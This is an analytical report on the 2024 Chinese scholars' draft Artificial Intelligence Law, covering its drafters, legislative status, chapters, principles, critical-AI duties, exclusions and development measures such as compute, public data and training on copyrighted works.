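# The Chinese scholars' draft AI Law of 2024: structure, principles and provisions for promoting AI development

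## What the draft is, who wrote it and how it is arranged

In March 2024 a group of Chinese experts, most of them legal scholars, published an unofficial draft of a national law on artificial intelligence (AI). *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a complete statute of nine chapters and 96 articles, with penalties, definitions and a blank in the last article for the date of entry into force. It is usually called the scholars' draft, after its English subtitle, "Draft for Suggestions from Scholars". The Chinese phrase means a draft that scholars propose, not one on which a government body wanted their comments. China still had no comprehensive AI law as of November 2026, so no court or ministry applies the text, but it is evidence of what some well-placed experts thought such a law should contain.

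The group released the draft at a conference on 16 March 2024, as Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported. The European Parliament had voted for the EU's AI Act days before. Most English-language readers know the draft through a May 2024 translation from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In its covering note, CSET describes the text as a preliminary draft of "China's proposed AI Law", which makes it sound more official than it is. The entry in AGORA, CSET's database of AI rules, is clearer because it marks the text as proposed and not enacted (*Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)*, 2024).

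### Where a scholars' draft stands in Chinese lawmaking

The draft followed an official announcement that the State Council, China's cabinet, was preparing an AI law. The announcement came in the State Council's annual legislative plan, released on 6 June 2023 (State Council, 2023). The plan put forward 17 draft laws for deliberation by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), which passes most Chinese statutes. The plan's project list, the State Council's *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), names a responsible ministry or agency for each of those bills. It also lists 34 bills that the State Council was only preparing to submit, including the AI law, and names no drafting body for any of them.

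Later accounts tend to blur the bill's status. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, place it under draft laws "to be submitted" and read its reappearance in 2024 as a sustained commitment. But Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, notes that when the bill reappeared it was again only a preparatory project. So in March 2024 officials intended to write an AI law, but there was no official text for the scholars to respond to.

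Wan (2026), in *How do National People's Congress and its Standing Committee work in legislation*, divides the legislative procedure into four stages (introduction, deliberation, vote and promulgation), all under the leadership of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Under the National People's Congress (NPC)'s *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), the State Council, certain other central bodies, the NPC's special committees or a group of ten Standing Committee members can submit a bill to the Standing Committee. The Standing Committee normally deliberates on it at three meetings and publishes the draft for at least 30 days of comment. It passes the bill by a majority of all its members, and the president then signs an order promulgating the law. NPC Observer, a site that tracks the legislature, says the three reviews typically span six to fourteen months and calls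 the signature a formality, since the president has no veto. Contested bills can take much longer. According to Wan, the Standing Committee deliberated on the property law seven times before sending it to the full congress.

Professors cannot submit a bill, but the Legislation Law allows the responsible body to invite experts to help draft legislation on technical subjects, or to entrust the drafting to experts or a research institution. It is unclear whether anything like that happened here. MLex's *Chinese experts produce proposal for law to balance AI development, security needs* (2024) reported that the group worked at the government's instigation. However, the drafters mention no such request in *人工智能法* ("The AI law"), the essays they published two months later in a Beihang University journal (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

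Even an official request would not guarantee a scholars' draft much influence on the final law, as the history of China's privacy law shows. DigiChina's *China’s Draft Privacy Law Both Builds On and Complicates Its Data Governance* recounts that the State Council asked the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) to work out such a law in 2003, and a team there had a draft by 2005. The effort then stalled for years. Webster and Zhou, in *Forum*, a discussion of a rival AI draft from CASS, observe that some scholars' drafts feed directly into legislative work, but that little of the 2005 text is visible in the privacy law that took effect in 2021. Wang and colleagues cite the same law as an example of experts substantially shaping legislation. Both claims can be true, because scholars can keep advising long after lawmakers have dropped their text. This suggests that the AI draft's influence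 is more likely to appear as ideas in official measures than as articles copied into an eventual law. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reported that two or three scholars' versions usually precede an important law, so a competing draft was not unusual.

### The seven drafters

Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law (CUPL), led the group. She was also one of two Chinese experts on the United Nations' High-Level Advisory Body on AI. The other six drafters were:

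- Yang Jianjun, Northwest University of Political Science and Law
- Cheng Ying, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)
- Zhao Jingwu, Beihang University
- Han Xuzhi, East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zheng Zhifeng, Southwest University of Political Science and Law
- Xu Xiaoben, Zhongnan University of Economics and Law

The author list in the CSET translation shows six universities and CAICT, a research body under the industry ministry, so the group was not purely academic. Many accounts credit the draft to CUPL alone or to "seven law schools", the wording in Akin's *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024), a law firm's notice. Even Zheng, who is on that list, wrote of CUPL and others making up seven schools. The difference is small, but it matters because the draft is so concerned with industry. Cheng, a senior engineer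 in CAICT's policy and economics institute, wrote an essay in the Beihang collection that draws repeatedly on surveys of what AI companies want from a law.

### The nine chapters

| Chapter | Title | Articles | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | General Provisions | 1–13 | 13 |
| II | Development and Promotion | 14–31 | 18 |
| III | Protection of Users' Rights and Interests | 32–40 | 9 |
| IV | Obligations and Norms of Developers and Providers | 41–57 | 17 |
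| V | Supervision and Management | 58–68 | 11 |
| VI | Special Application Scenarios | 69–77 | 9 |
| VII | International Cooperation | 78–81 | 4 |
| VIII | Legal Liability | 82–93 | 12 |
| IX | Supplementary Provisions | 94–96 | 3 |

Chapter I states the law's purpose, scope and principles, which range from ethics and fairness to green development. Chapter II covers how the state should support the industry's growth, including by helping to supply computing power, data, money and trained people.

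Chapter III would give users rights to information and privacy. Anyone whose interests an AI decision significantly affects could ask for an explanation and for a human to take part in remaking the decision. Employers could not dismiss workers on the basis of an AI decision alone. The chapter also covers the ownership of AI-generated content.

The first nine articles of Chapter IV apply to developers and providers in general, who must assess security risks before launch, keep the records for at least three years, report major incidents and label AI output. The other eight add heavier duties, such as a new risk assessment every year, for "critical AI", a class limited to the most sensitive systems and largest models.

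Under Chapter V, existing departments would each oversee AI in their own field, with a national coordination mechanism above them, rather than a single AI regulator. A pilot scheme could offer selected companies some relief from liability.

Chapter VI covers nine uses or kinds of AI: government decisions, courts, news, medicine, social media bots, biometric recognition, self-driving vehicles, social credit and general-purpose AI. In government decisions, courts and medicine, an AI decision may serve only as a reference for human judgement. The drafters do not seem to fully agree on this chapter. Zheng defends it as a way to settle typical problems in general terms and so guide later industry-specific laws. Cheng would leave matters such as road-test access and medical liability to those laws, arguing that a basic AI law should be broad rather than detailed.

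Chapter VII commits China to take part in global AI governance and help developing countries, and reserves a right to take countermeasures against foreign restrictions on Chinese citizens or organisations in AI. Under Chapter VIII, a company would face a fine of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or five percent of the previous year's turnover for serious violations. The chapter also reduces or waives penalties for firms that run an effective compliance system and cooperate with investigators. Chapter IX contains the definitions and exclusions, and leaves the effective date unspecified.

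Chapter II, on development, is the longest of the nine chapters and comes before any chapter on rights or duties. According to Zhang, this placement was deliberate. Her essay argues that China is a "leading catcher-up" in AI and that its law ought to have a chapter on promotion. The order is decent evidence of what the drafters wanted readers to notice first, but weak evidence of what the law would do. Chapter II is only one article longer than Chapter IV, and the chapters on rights, duties, supervision, special uses and liability together hold 58 of the 96 articles. No clause makes Chapter II prevail when it conflicts with other chapters. The order is also not distinctive, since the rival CASS draft puts development second too.

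### Who and what the draft covers

Article 94 defines AI as "technology that utilizes computers to simulate human intelligent behavior" for uses such as prediction, recommendation, decision-making or generating content, whether for special or general purposes. In his essay, Han worries that the usual academic definition, which stops at simulating intelligent behaviour, would cover a great many ordinary automated systems, so he recommends adding the purpose and the use. This probably doesn't narrow the definition much, because plenty of conventional software predicts or recommends something, and Article 94's list of uses is open-ended. The definition that Wang and colleagues adapt from the EU's AI Act at least requires "a certain degree of autonomy", which Article 94 does not.

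The draft regulates the development, provision and use of AI products and services rather than the technology itself, because Han reasons that law can govern only what people do. It includes products because Han also wanted the law to cover things like self-driving cars and surgical robots. Existing Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI come from the internet regulator and cover services.

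Article 94 accordingly gives brief definitions of three roles. A developer develops AI products and services, a provider provides them and a user uses them. Each can be a person or an organisation, and one company can hold several roles at once. For example, a firm that trains a model and sells access to it is both developer and provider. The draft does not say at what point a business that adapts someone else's model becomes a developer. The distinction would matter a good deal in practice because several duties apply to some roles but not others.

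"User" is the most awkward of the three terms. Under Article 94, it covers both a person asking a chatbot for a recipe and a bank that runs loan applications through an AI system, but not the loan applicant, who has the most to lose. Article 35 addresses this by giving a right to an explanation to anyone whose interests the system may significantly affect.

Han presents the three roles as a way to follow AI along its whole chain, whereas the EU's law starts when a system goes on the market or into service. Article 95 of the draft excludes some activities, including scientific research.

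Article 2 would apply the law to AI activities within China and to activities elsewhere that "may affect" China's national security or public interest, or the rights of people and organisations in China. A foreign developer could therefore be covered without selling anything there. The translators point out that the Chinese terms for inside and outside refer to the border of the mainland, so a laboratory in Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan would be covered only if its activities might have such effects. The draft leaves open how an authority would enforce the law against a company with no presence in China. For instance, no article requires such a company to appoint a local representative. Xu told Global Times that for foreign companies operating in China, the draft adds no obligations beyond the existing rules on foreign investment.

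The Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which recurs throughout the draft, means both "safety" and "security". The translators chose between them case by case, so an argument based on the difference between the two English words relies on the translators' choices rather than the Chinese text. For example, the English has a principle of "safety" in Article 7 and "security obligations" in Article 41, where the Chinese has *anquan* both times. The AGORA version sometimes has "safety and security" instead, as in Article 4, where the original CSET document has only "safety".

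The Chinese word *anquan* is broad. In his essay, Yang adopts a list from a 2023 Chinese white paper on AI standards that includes resistance to attack, reliability, transparency, explainability, fairness and privacy under the term. He adds national security and the security of China's technological development and innovation, and under that last meaning falling behind in AI is also an *anquan* problem.

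## Its general principles and the balance between development and security

Article 1 of the scholars' draft gives the law five aims, in this order: to promote innovation in AI, to help the industry develop healthily, to regulate the development, provision and use of AI, to safeguard national security and the public interest, and to protect the rights and interests of people and organisations. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a translation of the first version by the rival group at CASS, opens with regulating AI and safeguarding "national sovereignty, development, and security", and mentions promotion only afterwards, in the phrase "safe development". The difference in order probably wouldn't decide many cases, because Article 1 of the scholars' draft doesn't give earlier aims priority over later ones.

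Articles 3 to 13 then set out eleven principles.

| Article | Principle | Whom it addresses | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ethics | Developers, providers and users | Put people first, respect freedom and dignity, control ethical risks |
| 4 | Innovative development | The state | Support innovation under "inclusive and prudential supervision" and assure safety |
| 5 | Fairness | Developers, providers and users | No unreasonable differential treatment |
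| 6 | Transparency and explainability | Developers, providers and users | Explain a system's purpose and main workings |
| 7 | Safety and accountability | Developers, providers and users | Take necessary precautions and bear legal liability |
| 8 | Proper use | Developers, providers and users | Obey the law, social morality and business ethics |
| 9 | Human intervention | Developers and providers | Assess and explain risks, set up human supervision and audits |
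| 10 | Infrastructure | The state | Expand and coordinate computing power, open up public data |
| 11 | Intellectual property | The state | Protect rights in AI and help turn research into products |
| 12 | Green development | The state and local governments | Save energy and protect the environment |
| 13 | Shared governance | The state | Government leads, with a role for society and the public |

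The draft deliberately puts ethics first among its principles. Zhang Linghan explains in her essay that an AI law should combine the rule of law with the rule of virtue. But under Article 3, companies are to control ethical risks only "in accordance with law", so most of the article's practical content would have to come from other rules. "Inclusive and prudential supervision", in Article 4, is a Chinese regulatory formula for giving new industries room while watching their risks. Article 4 is the only general principle that mentions both innovation and *anquan* (safety or security).

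The principles on infrastructure, intellectual property and green development are an odd fit with fairness and transparency, since they read more like industrial policy. The difference matters for enforcement because Article 82 lets authorities act against any AI activity "in violation of the provisions of this Law". Read literally, this covers the principles too, so an authority could warn a company for failing to "respect social morality" under Article 8, and fine it if it refused to change. That is a surprising amount of discretion to leave to officials in a draft so concerned with encouraging industry. The first CASS version avoids the problem by tying its general penalty to a list of specific articles.

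### "Equal weight" in Article 78

The official formula for the balance, "equal weight to development and security", appears in Article 78, on international governance, and not in the general principles. It comes almost word for word from the Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*), which China issued in October 2023. Article 78 also repeats the Initiative's calls on all countries to follow a common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable concept of security and to build open, fair and effective governance.

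The placement is puzzling because the title of Yang Jianjun's essay on the law makes equal weight to security and development the core goal. The first CASS version also begins its principles with a similar idea, that the state should "coordinate development and security". It is unclear whether the scholars' group deliberately left the formula out of Chapter I. A regulator deciding how strictly to treat a domestic company would have to rely on Article 4, which leans towards innovation but also promises safety.

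The Initiative is firmer than the draft on human control. It calls on developers to always keep AI under human control, whereas the draft's Article 9, despite its heading, requires only mechanisms for human supervision and audit. Article 55 goes somewhat further for the most sensitive systems, requiring their developers and providers to give users the means to supervise those systems effectively.

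### Three views of what the law is for

Yang treats security as the foundation of AI's long-term development. He argues that AI risks can spread to the state, society, companies and individuals, so the law should first guard against attacks, misuse and accidents, and promote the industry on that basis. He would write security into the law's purpose, its principles and its rules for particular uses. His argument is strongest for systems that are hard to withdraw. If a power grid comes to depend on an unreliable model, replacing the model may cost far more than testing it beforehand.

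Yang's position is also stricter than the draft he helped write. He would ban certain evaluations of people based on their faces or fingerprints and have the law prevent emotion detection at work and in education. The draft has neither ban. Article 74 allows AI to process biometric data for a specific and sufficiently necessary purpose, and Article 76 permits the use of AI in social credit scoring within limits. But Yang ends by warning that overly strict control could stifle the technology's vitality and creativity. He doesn't explain how lawmakers would know when control had become too strict.

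Zhang starts from international competition, in which, she writes, "not developing is the greatest insecurity". She cites a *People's Daily* report of Premier Li Qiang's meeting with German business representatives in June 2023, so the phrase seems to come from economic diplomacy rather than AI policy. Zhang argues that because China is a "leading catcher-up", its law should lighten providers' duties in supervision and liability and leave room for mistakes. For example, a rule might slow every developer in return for a small gain in safety. If Chinese firms fell behind as a result, the country might depend on foreign systems that it could neither inspect nor be sure of keeping.

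Zhang's essay rejects innovation at the expense of individual rights, so it is not an argument for a weak law. Her longer article *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* (2024) pairs promoting development with a people-centred design. Scholars outside the group share some of her worry. In *人工智能立法:欧盟经验与中国路径*, Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) call for a clear security floor but warn that "pan-securitisation", or treating too many questions as security questions, would harm innovation. Still, the slogan about insecurity doesn't specify which duties to cut. Almost any safety rule slows somebody down, and a serious accident could also set the industry back.

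Yang and Zhang disagree less than their starting points suggest. Both put their names to the same draft and support heavier duties for critical systems. But when nobody knows whether a duty will prevent much harm, Yang's reasoning favours imposing it, while Zhang's favours waiting.

Wang Yi, a legal scholar at CASS who did not work on the draft, argues in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026) that trying to balance efficiency, security and innovation is a mistake. In Wang Yi's view, lawmakers can't determine the right weights, partly because nobody can yet tell which problems need a law and which will disappear as the technology changes. Wang Yi thinks the law should instead aim to make AI trustworthy, and treats trust as something all three values depend on rather than a fourth value to weigh against them. Without trust, Wang Yi argues, companies spend heavily on isolating their data, users hesitate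 to adopt products and regulators fall back on strict advance approval. Wang Yi's proposed purpose clause would put a trustworthy order for AI applications first, followed by people's and organisations' rights and the healthy development of the technology.

The strength of this view is that it explains why technical safety may not be enough. A patient who can't get an explanation or challenge a decision may reject a perfectly accurate diagnostic system. But Wang Yi's detailed rules still involve trade-offs. The article proposes high, medium and low risk tiers, with mandatory filing for high-risk systems and lighter, after-the-fact supervision for the rest to limit compliance costs. Someone still has to weigh safety against cost to decide where each tier begins. People may also make the opposite mistake and trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Wang Yi would include user trust, measured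 partly by questionnaires, in regulators' assessments, which could reward companies for reassuring the public as well as for being safe.

Wang Yi's proposal would also rely mainly on strict liability for AI systems in direct contact with the public, so a company would pay for harm even if it did nothing wrong. In the scholars' draft, the liability rules for AI providers are less strict, even for critical AI. A law based on trust might therefore cost developers more than one based on Zhang's idea of development.

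### Heavier duties for critical AI

The rules on critical AI do more to set the balance than any of the principles. Article 50 puts four kinds of system in this class:

- AI used in critical information infrastructure
- AI with a significant impact on personal rights such as life, freedom and dignity
- foundation models, the large general models on which others build products, above a certain level of computing power, parameters and use
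- other cases that laws and administrative regulations specify

Developers and providers of critical AI systems must plan security measures alongside the system, set up a dedicated security body and name a responsible person. They must also disclose risks to users, prepare an emergency plan and report mergers or closures. Regulators can inspect and test the systems at random. If a critical system causes harm, Article 85 makes the provider liable unless it can prove it was not at fault. Providers of ordinary AI are liable only if they failed to meet their obligations under the law.

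Zhang presents this arrangement as relief for ordinary developers and providers, who escape the heavier duties. The draft leaves open the thresholds that determine how much relief they get. Article 50 gives no figure for computing power, parameters or users, and the criterion of a "significant impact" on life, freedom or dignity could cover most medical and self-driving systems and perhaps hiring tools. Under Article 61, regulators would grade AI by its economic and social importance as well as its potential harm, so a company could attract closer supervision partly because its product had succeeded.

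Ordinary providers would still have to assess risks before launch, monitor vulnerabilities and keep logs. For these general duties, Article 41 contains the draft's clearest test for weighing safety against cost. A company's precautions should match the size and probability of the risk, the level of technology and the cost of implementation. A company deciding how much testing is enough would probably find this far more helpful than the general principles, although the article doesn't specify how much weight cost should carry.

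### Relief for pilots and compliant firms

Article 66 would set up a pilot scheme, often called a regulatory sandbox, in which selected companies try out products under special supervision. Regulators could ease the rules on entry, risk assessment, audits and legal liability for these companies. How much this would help is hard to judge, because the article leaves the conditions, scope and duration to be set later. It also does not specify whether relief from liability could affect an injured person's claim for compensation. Yang could accept such a scheme as a controlled test and Zhang could accept it as room for mistakes, so whoever wrote its operating rules would have to make the disputed choices.

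Under Article 93, authorities may reduce or waive administrative punishment for companies that have broken the law despite an effective compliance system. To qualify, a company must cooperate with investigators, correct the problem and accept its penalty. Developers and providers who admit guilt could receive similar leniency for crimes, but users could not. Zhang describes the clause as a way to take account of the compliance burden on companies. It gives them a reason to invest in safety, which also fits Yang's view.

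The word "may" limits Article 93's value, because a company can't know in advance whether it will receive leniency. The first CASS version is more generous, saying that authorities should treat an administrative violation as minor and exempt it from punishment if the company's compliance system passes an evaluation. Either rule probably favours large companies, which can more easily afford compliance staff. Article 93 covers only administrative and criminal penalties, so victims could still sue.

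### The exclusions for research and open source

Under Article 95, the law "shall not apply" to personal or family use of AI, to AI research, or to free and open-source AI, meaning AI that its makers release for others to use and modify without charge. The Central Military Commission would regulate military AI separately.

Han Xuzhi argues in his essay that if the law covered pure research, many university laboratories would have to carry out risk assessments and meet data-quality duties, which would hold back innovation. He therefore separates research from product development. The law should cover the development of any product or service that eventually reaches third parties or the public, and work that never leads to one counts as research. He also argues that those who release open-source models can hardly control what others do with them, and that extra duties would damage an important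 part of the industry. He leaves private use to the Civil Code because he thinks the AI law should focus on relationships in which one side has much greater digital capability. He excludes military AI because its developers could not report to civilian regulators in the usual way.

These are sensible reasons, but Article 95 is broader than they require. Han's essay would exclude the act of *providing* free and open-source AI, whereas Article 95 excludes the AI itself. On a literal reading, a hospital could use a free open-source model to help with diagnoses and fall outside the law, even though it has full control over how it uses the model. The same reading would exempt the developer of a very large model from the critical AI duties if it released the model as free and open-source. The draft defines neither "free" nor "open-source", so it is unclear whether the law would apply if a company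 gave away a model but charged for running it.

A laboratory training a model for research may not know whether it will ever become a product, so it may be possible to apply Han's test only after the riskiest work is over. Article 95 also does not limit the exclusion to universities, so a company could train a powerful system, keep it in-house and describe the work as research.

The law also has a drafting problem, because Article 95 excludes several activities that the development chapter promotes. Article 19 commits the state to supporting open-source platforms, communities and projects, and Article 29 provides special funding for basic research. If the law doesn't apply to research or to free and open-source AI, it is hard to see how a laboratory or an open-source project could rely on either article. The drafters surely didn't intend this, since Han wants the law to support open source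 openly and strongly. A court could read the exclusion as covering only duties and penalties, because the promotion clauses are directed at the state rather than at researchers. But it would be simpler to rewrite Article 95 so that it lifts only the obligations.

Article 90 suggests that the drafters did not see open-source AI as wholly outside the law. Under this article, when a product built on a foundation model causes harm, the downstream business or user is normally liable, but the model's provider shares liability if it knew or should have known of illegal activity and failed to act. Open-source models are exempt from this shared liability. If Article 95 already put all free open-source AI outside the law, the exemption would matter only for open-source models that cost money, which seems unlikely to be what the drafters intended.

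The exemption follows from Han's point about control, though the case for it is weaker where a provider knows about a specific abuse and could act, such as by closing an account on its own platform. The article's second paragraph requires a foundation model's developer to sign an agreement on permitted uses, risks and liability with those who build on the model, and makes no exception for open source. A standard open-source licence might satisfy this requirement, but many such licences place few limits on use.

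### Tiers or a negative list

The CASS group would sort AI using a negative list, a published list of products and services that need a permit. Under the first version, a company would need the permit before starting research and development on anything listed. Applicants would have to be legal entities established in mainland China with a Chinese citizen in charge, and the regulator would normally have 45 days to decide after accepting an application. Providers of other AI would only have to file information within ten working days of launch. The scholars' draft has no such general permit requirement, although Article 49 preserves any licences that other laws require.

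Later versions kept the negative list and eased the other requirements. The record for *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) describes a system of licences and registration based on the list. Zhou Hui of CASS explains in the Beihang essays that providers outside the list would have to file only if they had more than a certain number of users, and that pure research and development outside it would need no filing. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, June 2025) also keeps the list, and adds a "safe harbor" from some liability for generative AI and more support for small firms.

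Wang and colleagues call the CASS approach centralised and precautionary and the scholars' draft flexible and tiered. They say the scholars' draft lets companies develop AI without barriers to entry and imposes compliance obligations only once an authority has designated them as critical. This description is too generous, although all five appear to have helped create the third version of the rival CASS draft and had no obvious reason to flatter the scholars' draft. The scholars' draft imposes general duties on every developer or provider it covers, whether or not its product is critical. Even for critical AI, Article 53 ties only registration to the official notice, giving the provider seven working days to register. The articles on security bodies, annual assessments and emergency plans don't say that a company can wait for a notice before complying.

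Zhou argues that the list is more predictable, because vague risk tiers would disrupt companies' plans and raise their costs. The missing thresholds in Article 50 support his argument. However, officials would write and periodically update the CASS list using nearly the same criteria as Article 61 (economic and social importance and potential harm), so it would be predictable only until its next revision.

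The bigger difference is whether a company needs permission before it starts. If the largest models were on the CASS list, the scholars' draft would almost certainly burden their developers less, since they could begin training without waiting for an official decision. A small company outside the list might prefer the CASS system because it would know that it needed no permit, whereas under the scholars' draft it could find out after launch that its product was critical.

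## What the development chapter provides on compute, models, data and talent

Chapter II of the draft by Zhang and colleagues (Articles 14 to 31) sets out what the state should supply to the AI industry. Zhang Linghan writes in an essay that such a chapter should start from what Chinese AI companies need and group its measures around algorithms, data and computing power ("compute"). The draft does this and adds articles on staff, research, customers, money and insurance.

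Article 14 requires provincial governments to include AI in their economic and social plans and to write AI plans of their own. Governments at every level must also adopt industrial policies that respect international trade norms and fair competition. This requirement could limit some later articles that favour certain suppliers.

### Compute

Under Article 15, the state would plan data centres and other compute infrastructure around the industry's needs, develop technical standards and let private companies take part. Builders would have to use "secure and trustworthy" basic software and hardware, a phrase the draft doesn't define. Article 18 commits the state to "independent controllability", the policy aim of mastering key technologies at home so that foreign suppliers can't cut them off. Officials could easily read Article 15 as a preference for Chinese chips, although it doesn't exclude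 foreign ones. If foreign chips were faster, that preference would raise developers' costs or slow their training.

The rule in Article 15 is also oddly strict compared with Article 51, which requires companies working with critical AI, the class under the heaviest duties, only to "give priority" to secure and trustworthy equipment. Article 15 has no such qualifier and covers all compute infrastructure, including a data centre that mostly runs harmless shopping assistants.

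Under Article 16, the state would decide where to put computing centres, connect them and explore a market in which owners trade computing capacity. For example, a centre with idle processors at night could sell that processing time to a company in another province. The state would also build public compute platforms and "assure" small and medium-sized firms of access to them, but the article sets no price, quota or test of eligibility.

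In their essay, Zhao Jingwu, one of the drafters, and Zhou Ruijue of Beihang University say that markets should lead. But they argue that the state should step in because some of the resources innovators need are public goods, and companies that get them first may obstruct later ones. This argument fits data better than compute. Many companies can use the same dataset at once, but a processor running one company's model is unavailable to others, so the case for public compute probably rests more on its price.

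Under the last paragraph of Article 16, if "significant risks" arise in running compute infrastructure, or the operator can no longer run it, authorities at provincial level or above may appoint another operator as trustee or have it take over. This would protect customers whose work depends on a failing data centre. But the article doesn't define "significant risks", limit how long a takeover can last, mention compensation or restrict the power to publicly funded centres. These gaps might reasonably make investors hesitate to build data centres, which would work against the chapter's aim of attracting investment.

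### Models and open source

Article 17 would have regulators direct industry bodies to draw up a catalogue of recommended models and write guidelines on how companies should share the benefits when models circulate. A catalogue could help a hospital or a small manufacturer choose a model without testing dozens. It could also become an informal list of approved products if government buyers relied on it. The article gives no criteria for inclusion and no way to challenge a refusal.

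The same article supports work on foundation models and on a basic theory of "general purpose artificial intelligence". Article 94 defines the term only as AI with broad cognitive capabilities that can be applied in multiple fields, so current chatbots may well qualify. Article 77, in a different chapter, requires developers of such systems to assess their safety regularly and report the results.

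Article 18 requires the state to support research on key technologies with funding and experimental facilities, but only if the research already has government money. A company therefore gets nothing under the article until officials have chosen its project. Article 19 encourages companies to publish source code, hardware designs and application services, but doesn't require them to. It also encourages them to settle licensing, intellectual property and responsibility by agreement.

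### Datasets and public data

Article 20 follows Chinese policy in treating data as a "factor of production", an economic input like land, labour or capital. It encourages organisations to build high-quality datasets and to develop tools and standards for data labelling (tagging examples, such as marking which scans show a tumour, so that a model can learn from them). Regulators would coordinate the supply of data to the industry. The article also requires "relevant entities" to share data revenue reasonably, but does not define these entities or a reasonable share.

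Article 21 requires provincial and higher-level governments to build pools of public data for AI, expand them, and ensure that small firms and individual developers can use open data fairly. This is one of the chapter's more concrete promises, but it may not fill the biggest gap. Cheng Ying, the drafter from the research body CAICT, writes in the collection by Yang and colleagues that Chinese datasets already draw mainly on local government portals and major news sites. More public data would help most if governments included records they have not yet released.

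### Training on copyrighted works

Article 24 would do more for developers than any other article in the chapter. It lets a developer train a model on other people's copyrighted data without permission or payment if the use meets three conditions:

- it has a different purpose or function from the data's original one
- it does not affect the normal use of the data
- it does not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate rights and interests

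The developer must still mark the source of the data conspicuously.

If a company trains a model on a newspaper's archive, its purpose is probably different from the newspaper's, because the newspaper published the articles to inform readers and the company wants the model to learn patterns of language. If the company instead copied questions and answers that a publisher had written to sell to AI developers, the purpose would be the same and the company would need a licence.

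The other two conditions are harder to apply. If newspapers begin selling training licences, a company that trains on their archives without paying arguably interferes with a normal use of them. But whether newspapers can sell such licences depends largely on whether the law requires developers to buy them, so the test becomes circular. A court would also have to decide whether authors are unreasonably harmed when a model trained on their work produces output that competes with it, such as cheap imitations of a novelist's work. CSET's covering note says that the draft allows training on copyrighted material "in most cases", but this would be true only if courts decided both questions largely in developers' favour.

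The duty to mark sources also raises practical problems. Article 24 doesn't specify where the mark should go. A model usually can't trace a sentence in its answer to a particular work, so a list in the model's documentation is more realistic than a label on every answer. Such a list would at least help authors discover that a company had used their work. Article 24 requires only the data's source, which might be a website, whereas Cheng's version of the rule protects the author's right to be named. It is also unclear whether a developer that forgot the mark would lose the exemption or only risk a penalty.

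Chinese law currently gives developers no such assurance. *Intellectual Property 2026*, a guide for lawyers (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2026), says that China has no clear general exception for text and data mining and advises against assuming that training is exempt. *Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024) found no reported Chinese case on whether developers could train on unlicensed works. An AI law could fill this gap without an amendment to the Copyright Law, which lists permitted uses of works but also allows others provided for in laws or administrative regulations.

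Cheng argues for such a rule because of a data shortage. Her research found that Chinese companies train large models mostly on foreign open-source datasets, and that work on high-quality domestic datasets lags well behind. She largely blames copyright, because it makes it hard to include commercial data or the contents of CNKI, China's main database of academic papers. She doesn't give figures or say how many companies took part, and companies that want free data have an interest in describing the shortage as a copyright problem. Still, her account is plausible, since a developer that needs millions of works can't easily negotiate for each one. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) also describes individual permissions as a practical difficulty for generative AI.

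Even if Cheng is right about the shortage, Article 24 would solve only part of it. The article would let developers copy a work without permission, but it wouldn't require anyone to give them access to it. CNKI could keep its papers behind a paywall, and developers without access still couldn't use them.

Cheng also argues that other countries are more generous. She cites American cases that lean towards treating training as fair use, a Japanese rule that copyright doesn't restrict training data, and a provision of the EU's AI Act on the reuse of personal data in regulatory sandboxes. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the EU provision isn't about copyright and Japan's exception doesn't apply where the use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. American rulings have also been less uniform since she wrote. In February 2025, for instance, a federal court in Delaware rejected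 Ross Intelligence's fair use defence for using Thomson Reuters' material to train a legal research tool.

Rights holders object mainly to the lack of payment. The China Written Works Copyright Society, which represents authors, argues that AI companies must pay "reasonable" compensation if they profit from other people's works, according to MLex's *Chinese copyright group urges AI firms to pay for commercial use* (2024). Some scholars also think free training goes too far. MLex's *Chinese scholar challenges AI industry's fair-use defense in copyright debate* reports that Hu Kaizhong, a law professor, thinks most AI training in China fails the legal standard for fair use.

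The rival CASS group leaves more room for payment. Zhou Hui proposes both fair use and statutory licensing, under which a developer needs no permission but pays a fee. *大模型数据训练的后端补偿机制* (2026), an article on compensating authors after the fact, warns that statutory licences would be expensive to run and the fees hard to distribute. It suggests that AI companies first share profits through the organisations that manage authors' rights, and that the state later consider a special tax. Article 24 doesn't rule out such a tax, so lawmakers could allow free training and still raise money for authors. The draft's fault is that it lets developers train on authors' work without paying and gives authors only a mention of the source.

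Collecting training data carries legal risks beyond copyright. 叶, 赵 and 陆 (2026), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, warn in *AI 纠纷解决（二）* that large-scale scraping can count as unfair competition if it substitutes for the original platform's service or free-rides on its data. Li Mingxuan (2025), in *论大模型训练数据的合理使用*, argues that growing protection for property interests in data threatens the main ways of collecting training material, and proposes extending fair use to those interests. Article 24 does not extend fair use that far, nor does it remove the duty in Article 34 to protect personal information.

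### Staff, research, customers and money

Article 30 supports AI courses, training and staff exchanges. It would also have the state explore new ways to evaluate researchers, manage projects and reward people who turn research into products. Cheng recommends the same three reforms in her essay. Article 31 covers the general public's digital skills, including the ability to evaluate digital products and use them safely, and requires governments to organise education on AI and the law.

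Articles 25 and 27 support security technology and joint work between companies, universities and research institutes. Article 27 puts companies in the lead. That makes sense if the aim is to develop products, but it could leave less support for research without an obvious customer.

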